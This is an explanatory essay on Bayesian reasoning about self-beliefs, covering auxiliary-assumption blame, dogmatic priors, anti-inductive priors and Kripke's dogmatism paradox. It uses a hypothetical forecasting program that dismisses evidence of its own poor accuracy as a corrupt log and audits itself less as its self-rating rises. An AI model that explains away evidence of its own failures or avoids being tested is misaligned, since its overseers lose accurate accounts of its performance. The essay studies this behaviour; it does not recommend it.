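# Agents that protect a belief about themselves against contrary evidence

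## What does it mean for an agent to protect a belief about itself?

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Most reasonably complex agents hold beliefs about themselves, such as how good they are at something or what they did yesterday, and some of those beliefs are false. Experience often fails to correct the false ones, because evidence counts for or against a belief only when combined with other assumptions, and the agent can give up one of those assumptions instead of the belief. Philosophers of science, statisticians, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied parts of this behaviour, which has no settled name.

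Suppose a forecasting program predicts every evening whether the next day's electricity demand will be low, medium or high, and the three outcomes are equally common. The program believes that it is accurate, meaning right on 80% of days. Random guessing would be right on about a third. One day the program reads the log of its last hundred forecasts, finds that 30 were right, and concludes that the log is corrupt.

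That conclusion could be sensible, since logs are sometimes wrong, or it could come from a program that would explain away any bad result. Telling these cases apart requires some basic probability theory, mostly multiplication.

The protected belief is a *self-hypothesis*, a hypothesis about the agent's own identity, ability, past actions, situation or prospects. Examples include "I am accurate", "I am human", "I saved the file" and "I will win the next round".

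### How evidence moves a belief

The program's *prior* is the probability it gives to being accurate before it looks at a piece of evidence, and its *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. Say the prior is 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. An accurate program scores a hit on 80% of days and a guesser on 33%, so a hit has a Bayes factor of 2.4 in favour of accuracy. For a miss, the factor is 20% divided by 67%, or 0.3. One miss lowers the odds that the program is accurate from 99:1 to 29.7:1, which is still a 97% probability. Four misses in a row lower them to 0.8:1, less than an even chance. If the log is certain to be correct, the probability that the program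 is accurate is below one in 10²³ after 30 hits and 70 misses.

*From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) treats Bayes' theorem as a consistency condition on beliefs, not as an empirical claim. An agent that obeys the laws of probability and updates by Bayes' rule is *coherent*, and a well-known argument for coherence concerns betting. Suppose the program put 75% on being accurate and 30% on not being accurate (figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*). It would pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if it is accurate and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is not. The two bets would cost $105 and return $100, so the program would lose $5 whether or not it is accurate.

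Coherence, however, puts almost no constraint on an agent's prior. According to the same encyclopedia entry, some coherent agents would see a hundred black ravens and become less confident that the next one will be black.

A coherent agent's expected posterior equals its prior, which at first seems to rule out protecting a belief at all. Before tomorrow's result, the program gives a hit a probability of 79.5% and a miss 20.5%. A hit would raise its confidence from 99% to 99.6%, and a miss would lower it to 96.7%. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is 99%, the same as the prior. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) derives the rule from the law of total probability and works through a less lopsided case. An analyst who has seen five successes in a row is 84% confident that the chance of success is unknown rather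 than one half. A sixth success would raise that confidence to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 60%. Success is about four times as likely as failure, so the small gain and the large loss cancel.

A coherent agent cannot expect new evidence to make it more confident. In the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that one can look for evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it. His example of breaking this rule is the witch trial as the priest Friedrich Spee described it in 1631, where both fear and calm in the accused counted as proof of guilt.

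The program can treat a good log as evidence that it is accurate and a bad log as evidence that the log is corrupt without breaking the rule, even though this can look like a way to keep its belief whatever the log shows. The rule constrains only the average of the agent's updated confidence across the results it foresees. How much a particular bad result lowers its confidence in one belief depends on which other beliefs the result could count against, such as the belief that the log is reliable.

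### Where the blame goes

Thirty hits in a hundred count against the program only if the log is accurate. The log's accuracy is an *auxiliary assumption*, one needed in addition to a hypothesis to derive a prediction. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) notes that every prediction depends on such assumptions, so a failed prediction can always be blamed on one of them. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

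Probability theory treats this as a matter of degree. Suppose the program is 90% sure that the log is sound, and that the likely fault is one that pairs forecasts with the wrong days, so that a third of them match by chance whoever made them. The 30 hits then fit a guesser with either kind of log or an accurate program with a corrupt log, but they almost rule out an accurate program with a sound log. Bayes' rule redistributes the probability of that last combination among the other three, which leaves the program 91% sure that it is accurate and 8% sure that the log is sound.

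Belief in accuracy has fallen by 8 percentage points, and belief in the log has fallen by 82. This difference makes the belief in accuracy a *protected belief*, meaning one that keeps its probability when evidence counts against it because other assumptions change instead. Protection comes in degrees and depends on the priors. If the priors were swapped, with 90% for accuracy and 99% for the log, belief in the log would fall only to 91%, while belief in accuracy would fall to 8%.

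The program has also kept to the rule about expected posteriors. Beforehand it gave a probability of 89% to seeing a log with something like 80 hits, which would have made it almost certain, and 11% to seeing a log like the one it found, which leaves it at 91%. Weighted by those probabilities, the two posteriors average 99%, which matches its prior. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* argues that an agent can weaken the counterevidence only by weakening the support as well, and the program's doubt about the log does both. A one-in-ten chance that the log is scrambled changes the factor for the first recorded miss from 0.3 to 0.37 and the factor for the first recorded hit from 2.4 to 2.26.

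A protected belief can therefore be reasonable. The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2019), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the example of the astronomer Le Verrier, who twice defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an unseen planet. He proposed Neptune to explain the orbit of Uranus, and telescopes found it. He also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist.

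The definition assumes that the agent has a belief to which it assigns some probability before and after seeing the evidence. But an agent may repeat a sentence without holding such a belief, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) warns against inferring a settled belief from a language model's first answer.

### Four routes to protection

The crudest way to protect a belief is to give it a prior that no evidence can change. If the program assigns probability 1 to the belief that it is accurate, the posterior is also 1 whatever the evidence, as Costa notes of any such belief. In terms of odds, certainty is infinite, and multiplying infinity by 0.3 leaves it infinite. Even after reading a thousand logs that showed poor accuracy, this program would conclude that all of them were corrupt. Bayesians disagree about whether coherence allows certainty about a matter of fact.

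Blaming auxiliary hypotheses doesn't require anything so extreme, as the program at 99% showed. People do something similar. Gershman suggests that someone who believes they are a good test-taker may blame a poor mark on a hard test, while someone who thinks they are bad at tests finds that explanation less plausible. A person whom a stranger judges unattractive can suppose that the stranger is harsh with everybody. But the excuse must already have some probability before the evidence arrives. *Evidence and Elimination* argues that Bayesian comparison penalises assumptions invented for the occasion, and the penalty can be large. If the program had given log corruption one chance in ten thousand instead of one in ten, the same 30 hits would have left it 1% sure of its accuracy.

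An agent can also protect a belief by avoiding tests of it. A coherent agent needs a reason to do this. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares choosing now with running a free experiment first, and on average the informed choice is never worse. The benefit can be very small, though. Suppose a program's forecasts earn its owner $80 a day if the program is accurate and $33 if it is guessing, while a fallback method earns $60. If the program is 99% confident that it is accurate, a conclusive test would add about 27 cents a day to the owner's expected earnings. A test that costs more than that isn't worth running, and the more confident the program is, the less the test is worth. People also avoid tests because bad news hurts. In an experiment by Eil and Rao that Gershman describes, people who believed they ranked near the bottom for intelligence or looks would pay to avoid learning their true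 rank.

Avoidance matters more when an agent's belief is about itself, because its own actions produce much of the evidence. A program that forecasts electricity demand will receive the demand figures whatever it believes, but it gets evidence of its own skill only if it makes forecasts and somebody scores them, and it may influence both. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that such control can bias a learner's estimates even if the learner has no prejudice. His learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the first results averaged above zero but only once more if they did not. The option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, but the learner's final estimate averages −0.14 because later tries dilute good first results much more than bad ones. Denrell calls this the hot stove effect.

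Bayesian learners do better, but most of them still underestimate when the quantities are normally distributed, even though their beliefs average out to the prior, as Bayes' rule requires. Denrell also proves that if good impressions lead to *fewer* further observations, most learners overestimate. This applies to a program that audits itself less the higher it rates its own performance.

The effect can be permanent. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) observe that it learns to predict the value of what it does but not, in general, of what it never tries. It explores too little, so it keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely. *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (2020) calls beliefs of this general kind self-confirming and distinguishes them from confirmation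 bias. The agent may handle every observation correctly but not get the observations that would correct its belief.

The remaining route, which includes confirmation bias, is to weigh evidence in a lopsided way that breaks Bayes' rule. Suppose a program multiplies its odds of being accurate by 2.4 for every hit and leaves them unchanged for every miss. Starting from 50%, it should expect to be at 62% after one more day, but a coherent agent cannot expect its own confidence to rise. The log with 30 hits in 100 would multiply its odds by about 250 billion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this violation to build a measure for language models. It regresses the change in belief on the initial belief across many questions and treats a positive slope as *belief entrenchment*, a tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean, whatever the evidence.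 The measure needs some care because Bayes' rule constrains what the agent itself expects, and an outsider who knows more can often predict how a coherent agent's beliefs will change. For example, anyone who knows that the forecasting program guesses can predict that honest scoring will lower its confidence.

People do appear to favor good news about themselves. In *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept*, participants changed their views of themselves more after positive feedback than after negative. In *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs* (Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues, 2025), 99 people estimated things like the heights of buildings and the weights of animals, and received rigged scores. In one category most scores beat the person's expectations, and in another most fell short. Within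 about a day the experimenters reversed the pattern without telling anyone, and the beliefs people had formed about their abilities were hard to shift. That resistance alone does not show bias, since someone who has received twenty mostly encouraging scores should need more than a few bad ones to change their mind.

Researchers disagree about how to explain such findings. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum holds that human belief revision serves a psychological immune system and does not approximate Bayesian inference. Gershman replies to such views that people who rate themselves highly have some reason to suspect the source of a low score, so the same behaviour would be a case of blaming the source instead of themselves. He concedes that whether people are rational in this way remains an open question. A lopsided response to feedback is, by itself, consistent with both accounts.

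### A strong belief that has earned its strength

Confidence of 99% is not suspicious in itself. Suppose the program began at even odds, and its operators then checked ten of its forecasts by hand and found eight right. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds by 2.4 and each miss multiplies them by 0.3, so ten days of ordinary performance are enough to justify odds of 99 to 1, even with both misses counted in full. In another essay, *Update Yourself Incrementally*, Yudkowsky recommends accepting small losses of confidence in this way, because if a belief is true, more supporting evidence will soon come in.

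An earned belief of this kind changes slowly because a lot of evidence supports it, but it does change. Four hand-checked misses in a row would bring the program below 50% confidence in its accuracy, which no run of misses could do to a program that was certain. The program also has to accept easy tests of its belief, and since it has blamed the log, an obvious test is to find another record. If a second record, kept separately and just as trustworthy as the first, also shows about 30 hits, the program's confidence in its accuracy falls from 91% to 50%. A third such record lowers it to 9%. A program that assumes a single fault behind all the records stays at 91% however many it reads, and whether that is stubbornness depends on whether the records share a source.

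## When can no amount of evidence change a Bayesian's mind?

The forecasting program that attributes every bad record to a single fault stays 91% sure of its accuracy however many records it reads, although it is not certain of anything. Certainty is therefore only one way a coherent agent can become immovable. A *dogmatic prior* is one under which the favoured belief survives any evidence the agent could get, or any it will ever gather. Some dogmatic priors appear to leave the belief open to revision.

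### Certainty and near-certainty

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to give probability 0 or 1 to anything except truths of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. Astronauts who bring back samples of cheese can't change the mind of someone who gives this idea probability 0, but they can if that person gives it one chance in a million.

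For most decisions, a probability of 0.999999 is as good as 1, but the two respond differently to evidence. Suppose that the program is 99.9999% sure of its accuracy, which is odds of 999,999 to 1, and that every test it fails has a Bayes factor of 2 against accuracy and so halves the odds. After 19 failed tests the program is 66% sure, after 20 it is 49% sure, and after 27 it is below 1%. The number of failed tests needed to overcome a stronger prior grows only with the logarithm of the odds. A program that allows one chance in a trillion of being wrong drops below even odds after 40 failed tests, and one that allows one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ does so after 333. A program that allows no chance of being wrong remains certain however many tests it fails.

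An agent can also assign a probability of zero by accident. Suppose the program begins by treating every long-run hit rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Because there are infinitely many such rates, each exact rate has probability zero, including 100%. Costa works through Laplace's version, in which the trials are sunrises. After n successes in a row, the agent's probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which climbs towards 1, but its probability that the successes will go on forever stays at zero. Harold Jeffreys proposed putting half of the prior on the exact rate of 100%, in which case 98 successes in a row raise the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to 99%. Costa objects that no data can determine how much of the prior the agent should put there.

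Rounding can have the same effect. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds a probability within about one part in 10¹⁶ of 1 to exactly 1. A program that starts at even odds and stores its confidence this way would become certain of its accuracy after a little over forty hits in a row, and no later run of misses could change that. Storing the logarithm of the odds avoids the problem.

### Hypotheses that predict the same thing

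The program at 91% is stuck, even though its prior has no zeros, because "accurate, with a corrupt log" and "guessing, with a sound log" both predict about a third hits. Before reading the log, the program gave the first combination a probability of 9.9% and the second 0.9%, a ratio of 11 to 1. Each entry in the log is equally probable under both, so its Bayes factor is exactly 1, and the ratio is still 11 to 1 after a million entries.

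This kind of tie preserves the agent's initial ratio, so it does not favour flattering beliefs in particular. Two programs with different priors could read the same log for years and come to agree about every future entry while still disagreeing about whether the forecasts are any good. Theorems on the merging of opinions guarantee only the agreement about future entries.

The tie holds only for evidence from the log. Suppose the operators check ten forecasts by hand against the electricity meters. An accurate program should get about eight right, and one that guesses should get three or four, whatever the state of the log. If the program gets three right, its confidence in its accuracy drops from 91% to about 3%, a drop that a million log entries could not cause.

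The program might instead suppose that it is accurate but that every check anyone could make is faulty in a way that makes it look like a guesser. This hypothesis predicts the same evidence as "I am guessing", so no evidence can separate the two, and only a low prior can count against it. A prior can also leave a decisive check available but make the agent avoid it by predicting a bad outcome from running it, as the Leike–Hutter prior does.

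### Expecting the past to reverse

Laplace's rule also covers mixed records. After n trials, it gives the next one a probability of success of (successes + 1)/(n + 2). For a program with 10 successes and 90 failures, that is 11/102, or about 11%. Suppose an agent swaps the counts and uses (failures + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability of success. The same record then gives 91/102, or about 89%. This agent has an *anti-inductive prior*. It expects the future to reverse the past, so repeated failure raises its expectation of success.

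The reversed rule is coherent. To find the probability of a whole sequence, the agent multiplies the probability of the first outcome by that of the second given the first, and so on. The probabilities of all the sequences add up to 1, and applying Bayes' rule to them gives back the reversed rule. For three trials, the sequences with at least two successes have the probabilities below, and swapping success and failure gives the other four.

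| Sequence | Laplace's rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| success, success, success | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| success, success, failure | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| success, failure, success | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| failure, success, success | 1/12 | 1/6 |

Under the reversed rule, success-success-failure has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8, and success-failure-success has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The two sequences contain the same outcomes, so the probability this agent assigns to a sequence depends on the order. Under Laplace's rule it does not, and statisticians call a prior with that property *exchangeable*.

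If an agent's prior over an infinite series of trials is exchangeable, meaning that it treats their order as irrelevant, a success never makes the next success less likely. Spohn (2005) cites this general result in *Enumerative Induction and Lawlikeness*. The case of a first success follows from Bruno de Finetti's theorem. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem*, such an agent must reason as if the trials were independent and all had the same fixed but unknown chance of success, θ. Its probability for a first success is the average of θ, E[θ], and its probability for two successes is E[θ²]. Given one success, the probability of another is therefore E[θ²]/E[θ]. This ratio is never less than E[θ], because the variance of θ, E[θ²] − E[θ]², cannot be negative.

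When the number of trials is finite, a loss can raise the chance of a win on the next trial, even if the order of results is irrelevant. Suppose a player holds 20 scratch cards and knows that exactly 10 of them win. If the first eight cards include only two winners, eight of the remaining twelve must win, so the chance for the next card has risen from 50% to 67%. In *Exchangeability and the Law of Maturity*, Bonassi, Stern and colleagues (2014) showed that an agent whose prior treats success and failure alike expects such reversals exactly when its prior for the total number of successes is bunched more tightly around half the number of trials than the number of heads from tossing a fair coin as many times. Their examples include a sweepstake with a fixed prize budget, seedlings competing in one pot, and litters of pigs, in which the number of males varies less than coin-tossing would predict.

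So "I have failed a lot, therefore I am due a success" can be sound reasoning when the stock of successes is limited. The argument gets weaker as the number of trials grows. Among N exchangeable trials, the correlation between any two cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1), since otherwise the variance of the total would be negative. This limit is −1/19 for the scratch cards, about −1/1,000,000 for a million trials, and zero for an endless series.

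Yudkowsky has written about possible minds with anti-inductive priors. When asked why they keep using a prior that has never worked, they answer that it has never worked before. In the 2023 online discussion *What is an anti-Occamian prior*, John Wentworth turns this joke into a definite hypothesis by describing an environment that always does the opposite of what an ideal predictor favouring the simplest explanation of the past would expect. An agent convinced that it lived in such an environment would usually be wrong in our world, and each mistake would make it more confident in that belief. Wentworth suggests that financial markets may behave somewhat like such an environment.

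The discussion began with the related question of whether a prior could always favour complicated hypotheses over simple ones. It could not if there are infinitely many hypotheses. If one has a probability of 0.01%, at most 9,999 others can be as probable, so every hypothesis beyond some length must be less probable than that one. Anti-inductive priors are still possible, as the reversed Laplace rule shows.

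Whether an anti-inductive agent could discover its mistake depends on what else it thinks possible. Suppose its entire prior is the reversed rule, and it fails 100 times in a row. It had given that record a probability of about one in 10¹⁶⁰. A human statistician would suspect that the rule was wrong, but the agent has no other rule to switch to, so it concludes that it has a 99% chance of succeeding next time.

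An agent can easily discover the mistake if it gives the ordinary Laplace rule even a tiny probability. After n failures in a row, the Bayes factor in favour of the ordinary rule is n!, the product of all the whole numbers up to n. Thirteen failures give a factor of about 6.2 billion, so an agent that initially gave Laplace's rule one chance in a billion would now be 86% sure of it. Another contributor to the discussion similarly argues that a prior over computer programs could keep an anti-inductive hypothesis permanently ahead only if it penalised rival hypotheses faster than exponentially as they get longer. A lasting anti-inductive belief therefore needs a prior close to one that gives its rivals the zero probabilities Lindley warned against.

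### Priors that leave the truth open and still miss it

An agent that keeps every possibility open can still fail to learn the truth. In papers from 1963 and 1965, the statistician David Freedman studied agents that observe a chance process repeatedly to try to learn its probabilities. If the process has finitely many possible outcomes, an agent whose prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth will converge on the truth. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, such an agent may become certain of something false.

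In an example similar to Freedman's, an agent records how many attempts it needs to complete each of a series of tasks. It actually succeeds on one attempt in four, but it puts half of its prior on the hypothesis that it succeeds on three in four. It spreads the other half over an infinite list of hypotheses under which it succeeds on one attempt in four but never needs more than a maximum of one, two, three and so on. The hypothesis with a maximum of 20 is wrong about only 0.3% of tasks, and those with higher maximums are even closer to the truth. The prior therefore gives some probability to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth.

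However, each hypothesis on the list is refuted by the first task that takes longer than its maximum. For a maximum of 20, this happens after about 300 tasks. Until then, the hypothesis's odds against "three in four" typically grow by a factor of nine per task, or about 10³⁰⁰ in all. If its prior probability was below one in 10³⁰⁰, it will probably be refuted before it becomes the more probable of the two. If the prior falls steeply enough along the list, the same happens to all the later hypotheses, and the agent grows ever more certain that it succeeds on three attempts in four.

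Freedman's theorems show that this failure is not confined to a few contrived priors. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) summarises them: with infinitely many outcomes, typical priors fail to find typical truths. "Typical" is a topologist's term here, meaning that the exceptions form a set that is negligible in a certain geometrical sense. This is not the same as being improbable, so the theorems do not imply that a sensible statistician will usually go wrong. Belot also notes that one class of priors, called tail-free, finds the truth whatever it is. Roughly, an agent with such a prior would hold separate opinions about its chance of success on the first attempt, on the second if the first fails, and so on, and would learn each chance from the part of the record that bears on it.

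The agent has no warning that its prior is bad. Belot explains that every prior gives probability 1 to the set of possible truths that an agent with that prior would eventually discover. The agent in the example would discover the truth if it succeeded on three attempts in four, or if any of the listed maximums were real, and its prior gives those cases a total probability of 1. Its confidence that it will learn the truth is therefore no evidence that it will.

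In 1986 Freedman and Persi Diaconis found a similar problem in an ordinary statistical task, estimating the centre of a symmetric scatter of measurements when its shape is unknown. Their prior gave probability to a wide range of centres and shapes. For some true shapes, the estimate kept swinging between two wrong values no matter how many measurements came in.

### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

In these cases, the prior prevents evidence from changing the agent's mind. In a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised the possibility that ordinary knowledge might entitle anyone to ignore evidence. Gilbert Harman published the argument the following year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car. Suppose a driver knows that their car is in the car park. Any evidence that it is somewhere else is evidence against a truth,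 so it is misleading. People should disregard evidence they know to be misleading. So when a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like it being towed away, the driver may disregard the report, then the towing company's call, and then the empty parking space.

Harman replied that getting the evidence can change what the driver knows. Before the colleague speaks, the driver knows that any such report would be misleading. Afterwards the driver may no longer know where the car is, and if so, no longer knows that the report is misleading. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* gives a Bayesian version. Suppose that knowing something requires a probability of at least 95% (odds of 19 to 1), and that the driver starts at 96% (24 to 1). Then any evidence against the belief with a Bayes factor above about 1.26 is enough to destroy the knowledge.

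This version requires that an agent can know something without being certain of it. Beddor points out that this conflicts with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is everything they know. An agent that updates on its evidence gives that evidence probability 1. On Williamson's view, it would therefore be certain of everything it knew, and new evidence could not lower that probability by Bayes' rule.

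Evidence too weak to destroy knowledge causes another difficulty. Suppose again that the forecasting program is 99% confident that it is accurate, and that knowledge requires 95% confidence. A single miss lowers its confidence to 97%, so it still knows that it is accurate. If it dismisses the miss as misleading and goes back to 99%, it can dismiss every later miss on the same grounds. Counted together, the first two misses would have lowered its confidence to 90%, below the threshold. A coherent agent has to lower its confidence after each miss, even while it still counts as knowing.

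Kripke saw a way around Harman's reply. A quick-thinking dogmatist could act before the evidence arrives, for instance by avoiding colleagues who might have seen the car. Beddor separates a plan to ignore evidence from a plan to avoid it. He argues against the first using a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make them ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason left to drink. Someone who foresees this cannot rationally form the intention. Similarly, a driver who can foresee that ignoring the report would be irrational cannot rationally plan to ignore it.

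The encyclopedia entry argues against planned avoidance of evidence by citing I. J. Good's 1967 proof that gathering evidence maximises expected value if it takes negligible resources. Skyrms's free experiment uses the same principle. The objection no longer applies when gathering evidence takes substantial resources.

The philosopher Rachel Fraser applies the paradox to scientists who clean their data. Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the charge of the electron using tiny charged droplets, and Millikan discounted droplets whose readings fell far outside the plausible range. The remaining readings gave a more precise value, and Millikan won the Nobel Prize in 1923. In 1978, the physicist Gerald Holton read the laboratory notebooks and was shocked by how many unfavourable readings Millikan had never reported. Fraser considers the procedure circular, but a defender can answer that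 strong data can legitimately show that weak data are faulty. As with the program's doubts about its log, an experimenter who discounts stray readings because droplets may be faulty must also place slightly less trust in the readings that fit.

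## How do added assumptions absorb the blame for failed predictions?

Millikan kept his value for the electron's charge by blaming stray readings on faulty droplets. Anyone whose prediction fails can look for a similar excuse. Bayes' rule determines how much blame each assumption should get. It also explains why some excuses become less plausible with repeated use while others never do.

### From Duhem to the protective belt

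The Duhem–Quine thesis began as Duhem's claim about theoretical physics. In 1951 Quine extended it to all of a person's beliefs, including those about geography and logic. He compared these beliefs together to a field of force that meets experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with them, the person has many choices about which beliefs to change.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described scientists as treating a few central claims as a hard core and surrounding them with a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, they change those assumptions and keep the core. Lakatos accepted this practice, but judged it by whether successive versions of a theory made new predictions and whether some of those came true.

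Some added assumptions look like poor repairs to a theory. Physicists in the late nineteenth century thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and Michelson and Morley reported experiments that seemed to contradict this. FitzGerald and Lorentz defended the ether theory by assuming that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to produce these results. As Gershman recounts, Karl Popper found this unsatisfactory because it only brought theory and experiment back into agreement.

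### What one failure should cost

None of this settles how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in the core. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' rule to calculate this for a nineteenth-century discrepancy in the Moon's motion. He showed that the discrepancy could leave an astronomer's confidence in Newton's theory almost intact while destroying confidence in the assumption that tidal friction was too small to matter. Michael Strevens published a general formula for such calculations in 2001.

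A made-up example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the forecasting program fails a pass-or-fail test set by its operators. Before the test, it was 90% sure that it was accurate (h) and, independently, 60% sure that the test data were clean (a). If both were true, it was certain to pass. The probability of failure was the same in each of the other three cases.

| Case | Before the test | After the failure |
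|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clean data | 54% | 0% |
| Accurate, bad data | 36% | 78% |
| Inaccurate, clean data | 6% | 13% |
| Inaccurate, bad data | 4% | 9% |

The failure rules out the first case. The other three add up to 46%, so dividing each by 0.46 brings the total back to 100% and keeps their proportions. The program's belief in its accuracy falls from 90% to 78%, and its belief in the data falls from 60% to 13%.

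In odds the rule is very short. The odds on accuracy were 90 to 10 and are now 36 to 10, so the failure has multiplied them by 0.4, which is the probability the program gave to bad data:

odds of h after failure = odds of h before × (1 − P(a))

Strevens's formula gives the same result as a probability, and it also covers cases in which the agent's trust in the auxiliary depends on h:

P(h | failure) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

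A failure therefore lowers the agent's confidence in itself more when the agent trusts the test more. If the program had been 95% sure that the data were clean, the failure would have left it only 31% sure of its accuracy. If it had been 20% sure that the data were clean, it would still be 88% sure of its accuracy. The drop also depends on how confident the agent was in itself to begin with. With the same 60% trust in the data, a program that starts out 99% sure of its accuracy drops by less than two percentage points, and one that starts at 50% drops by 21. This arithmetic underlies Gershman's point that people who rate themselves highly have some reason to suspect a harsh critic.

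### When the excuse fits the failure

Strevens assumed that the failure affects h only by ruling out the case in which h and a are both true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this is a much stronger assumption than it appears to be. In the example, an accurate program with bad data has to fail exactly as often as an inaccurate program. Without that assumption, the odds need another factor:

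odds of h after failure = odds of h before × (1 − P(a)) × P(failure | h, not a) / P(failure | not h)

Suppose bad data make an accurate program fail half the time, while an inaccurate program fails nine times in ten. The extra factor is 0.5/0.9, and belief in accuracy falls to 67% instead of 78%. Bad data now excuse the failure less, because an accurate program would often have passed despite them.

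The factor can also favour the program. Suppose it fails because every forecast, though correct, is attached to the wrong date. Bad data might produce this pattern half the time, and an inaccurate forecaster only once in a hundred. The extra factor is then 50, and the program ends up assigning a 99.4% probability to its own accuracy, higher than before it failed. The discovery of Neptune similarly turned an apparent refutation of Newton's theory into support for it.

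Gershman needs something close to Strevens's assumption, and he defends it by claiming that people expect only a few of the possible explanations to be likely and expect causes to produce their effects almost every time. If both claims are true, the excuses that come to mind after a failure will be ones that would have made the failure nearly certain. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment in which Perfors and Navarro asked people to invent rules that pick out numbers from 1 to 1,000. In 83% of cases, the rule picked out a fifth of the numbers or fewer. In another experiment, Schulz and Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time, and the children inferred that something hidden was blocking it. These findings suggest that people readily look for hidden causes, but they don't establish that the causes people settle on are probable.

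### Fresh excuses and reusable ones

An observer can rarely tell from a single failure whether an agent is being stubborn. Suppose the program keeps failing tests and the simple rule applies again, with no extra factor. If each test depends on a separate assumption that the program considers 60% likely, such as clean data the first time, a correct clock the second and a working weather feed the third, each failure multiplies the odds that its belief about itself is true by 0.4. The calculation is different if one excuse covers every test, such as "all the tests are rigged".

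| Failed tests | Belief in accuracy, fresh excuse each time | Belief in accuracy, one excuse for all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 59% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 78% |
| 5 | 8% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 78% |

The program loses 12 points once for the reusable excuse and none afterwards. As with the corrupt log, the cases that remain after the first failure all predict the same results.

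An excuse that can be reused indefinitely is harder to find than the table suggests, because of the factor that Strevens left out. If rigged tests make an accurate program fail half the time and an inaccurate one fail nine times in ten, each further failure multiplies the odds that the program is accurate by 0.56. Belief in its accuracy falls from 67% after the first failure to 53% after the second and about 1% after the tenth. The excuse can protect that belief indefinitely only if it makes accurate and inaccurate programs equally likely to fail.

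An agent's belief can also survive endless failures if the agent excuses each one with a new auxiliary assumption, but only if its confidence in those assumptions shrinks quickly enough. If its confidence in them is p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, all below 1, then n failures multiply its original odds by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). When p is small, 1 − p is close to e⁻ᵖ, so the product behaves roughly like e raised to minus the sum of the p's. As failures continue, the product levels off above zero if that sum is finite and shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit.

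If the program's trust in each new test is half its trust in the one before (60%, 30%, 15% and so on), the sum of these values never exceeds 1.2, and the program's belief in its accuracy never falls below about 65%. If its trust falls more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original 60%, the sum grows without limit. The program's belief in its accuracy then drops below 50% after 11 failures and below 1% after about 22,000.

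The program that halves its trust each time still believes that it is accurate. But by the tenth test, it gives only about one chance in a thousand to the conditions under which its accuracy would guarantee a pass, so it has almost stopped expecting its accuracy to show up in a test result.

People, and even rats, seem to revise a belief more readily when keeping it would take many excuses instead of one. In a study by Weber and Crocker that Gershman describes, participants read about members of a group, some of whom had traits that didn't fit the stereotype. They revised the stereotype more when the misfit traits were spread over many members than when a few members had most of them. People can put a few odd members in a category of their own, so that one exception covers all the misfit traits. Rats that have learned to fear a tone gradually stop freezing if no shock follows it, but the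 fear often returns later. It returns less when the harmless tones occurred in several different places. Gershman suggests this is because a rat that hears them in a single place has only one exception to make, though he presents the parallel as only suggestive.

### Do people rescue their beliefs rationally?

The best evidence for Gershman's view comes from an experiment by Dorfman, Bhui, Hughes and Gershman that varied what participants could blame for a failed prediction and measured the effect on learning. Participants played prospectors who chose repeatedly between two mines, each with a fixed chance of containing gold. Some were told that a tycoon would sometimes replace a mine's contents with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. Nobody was told when this had happened.

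If a tycoon may be leaving gold in a mine, gold could come from the tycoon, but rocks can only reflect the mine itself. If a bandit may be stealing the gold, the bandit could be responsible for the rocks. A Bayesian should therefore learn more from bad results in the tycoon's world than in the bandit's, and participants did. They also favoured good news overall, which the tycoon and bandit story does not explain. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust the blame when given a new explanation, but weaker evidence that the explanations they already had have sensible probabilities.

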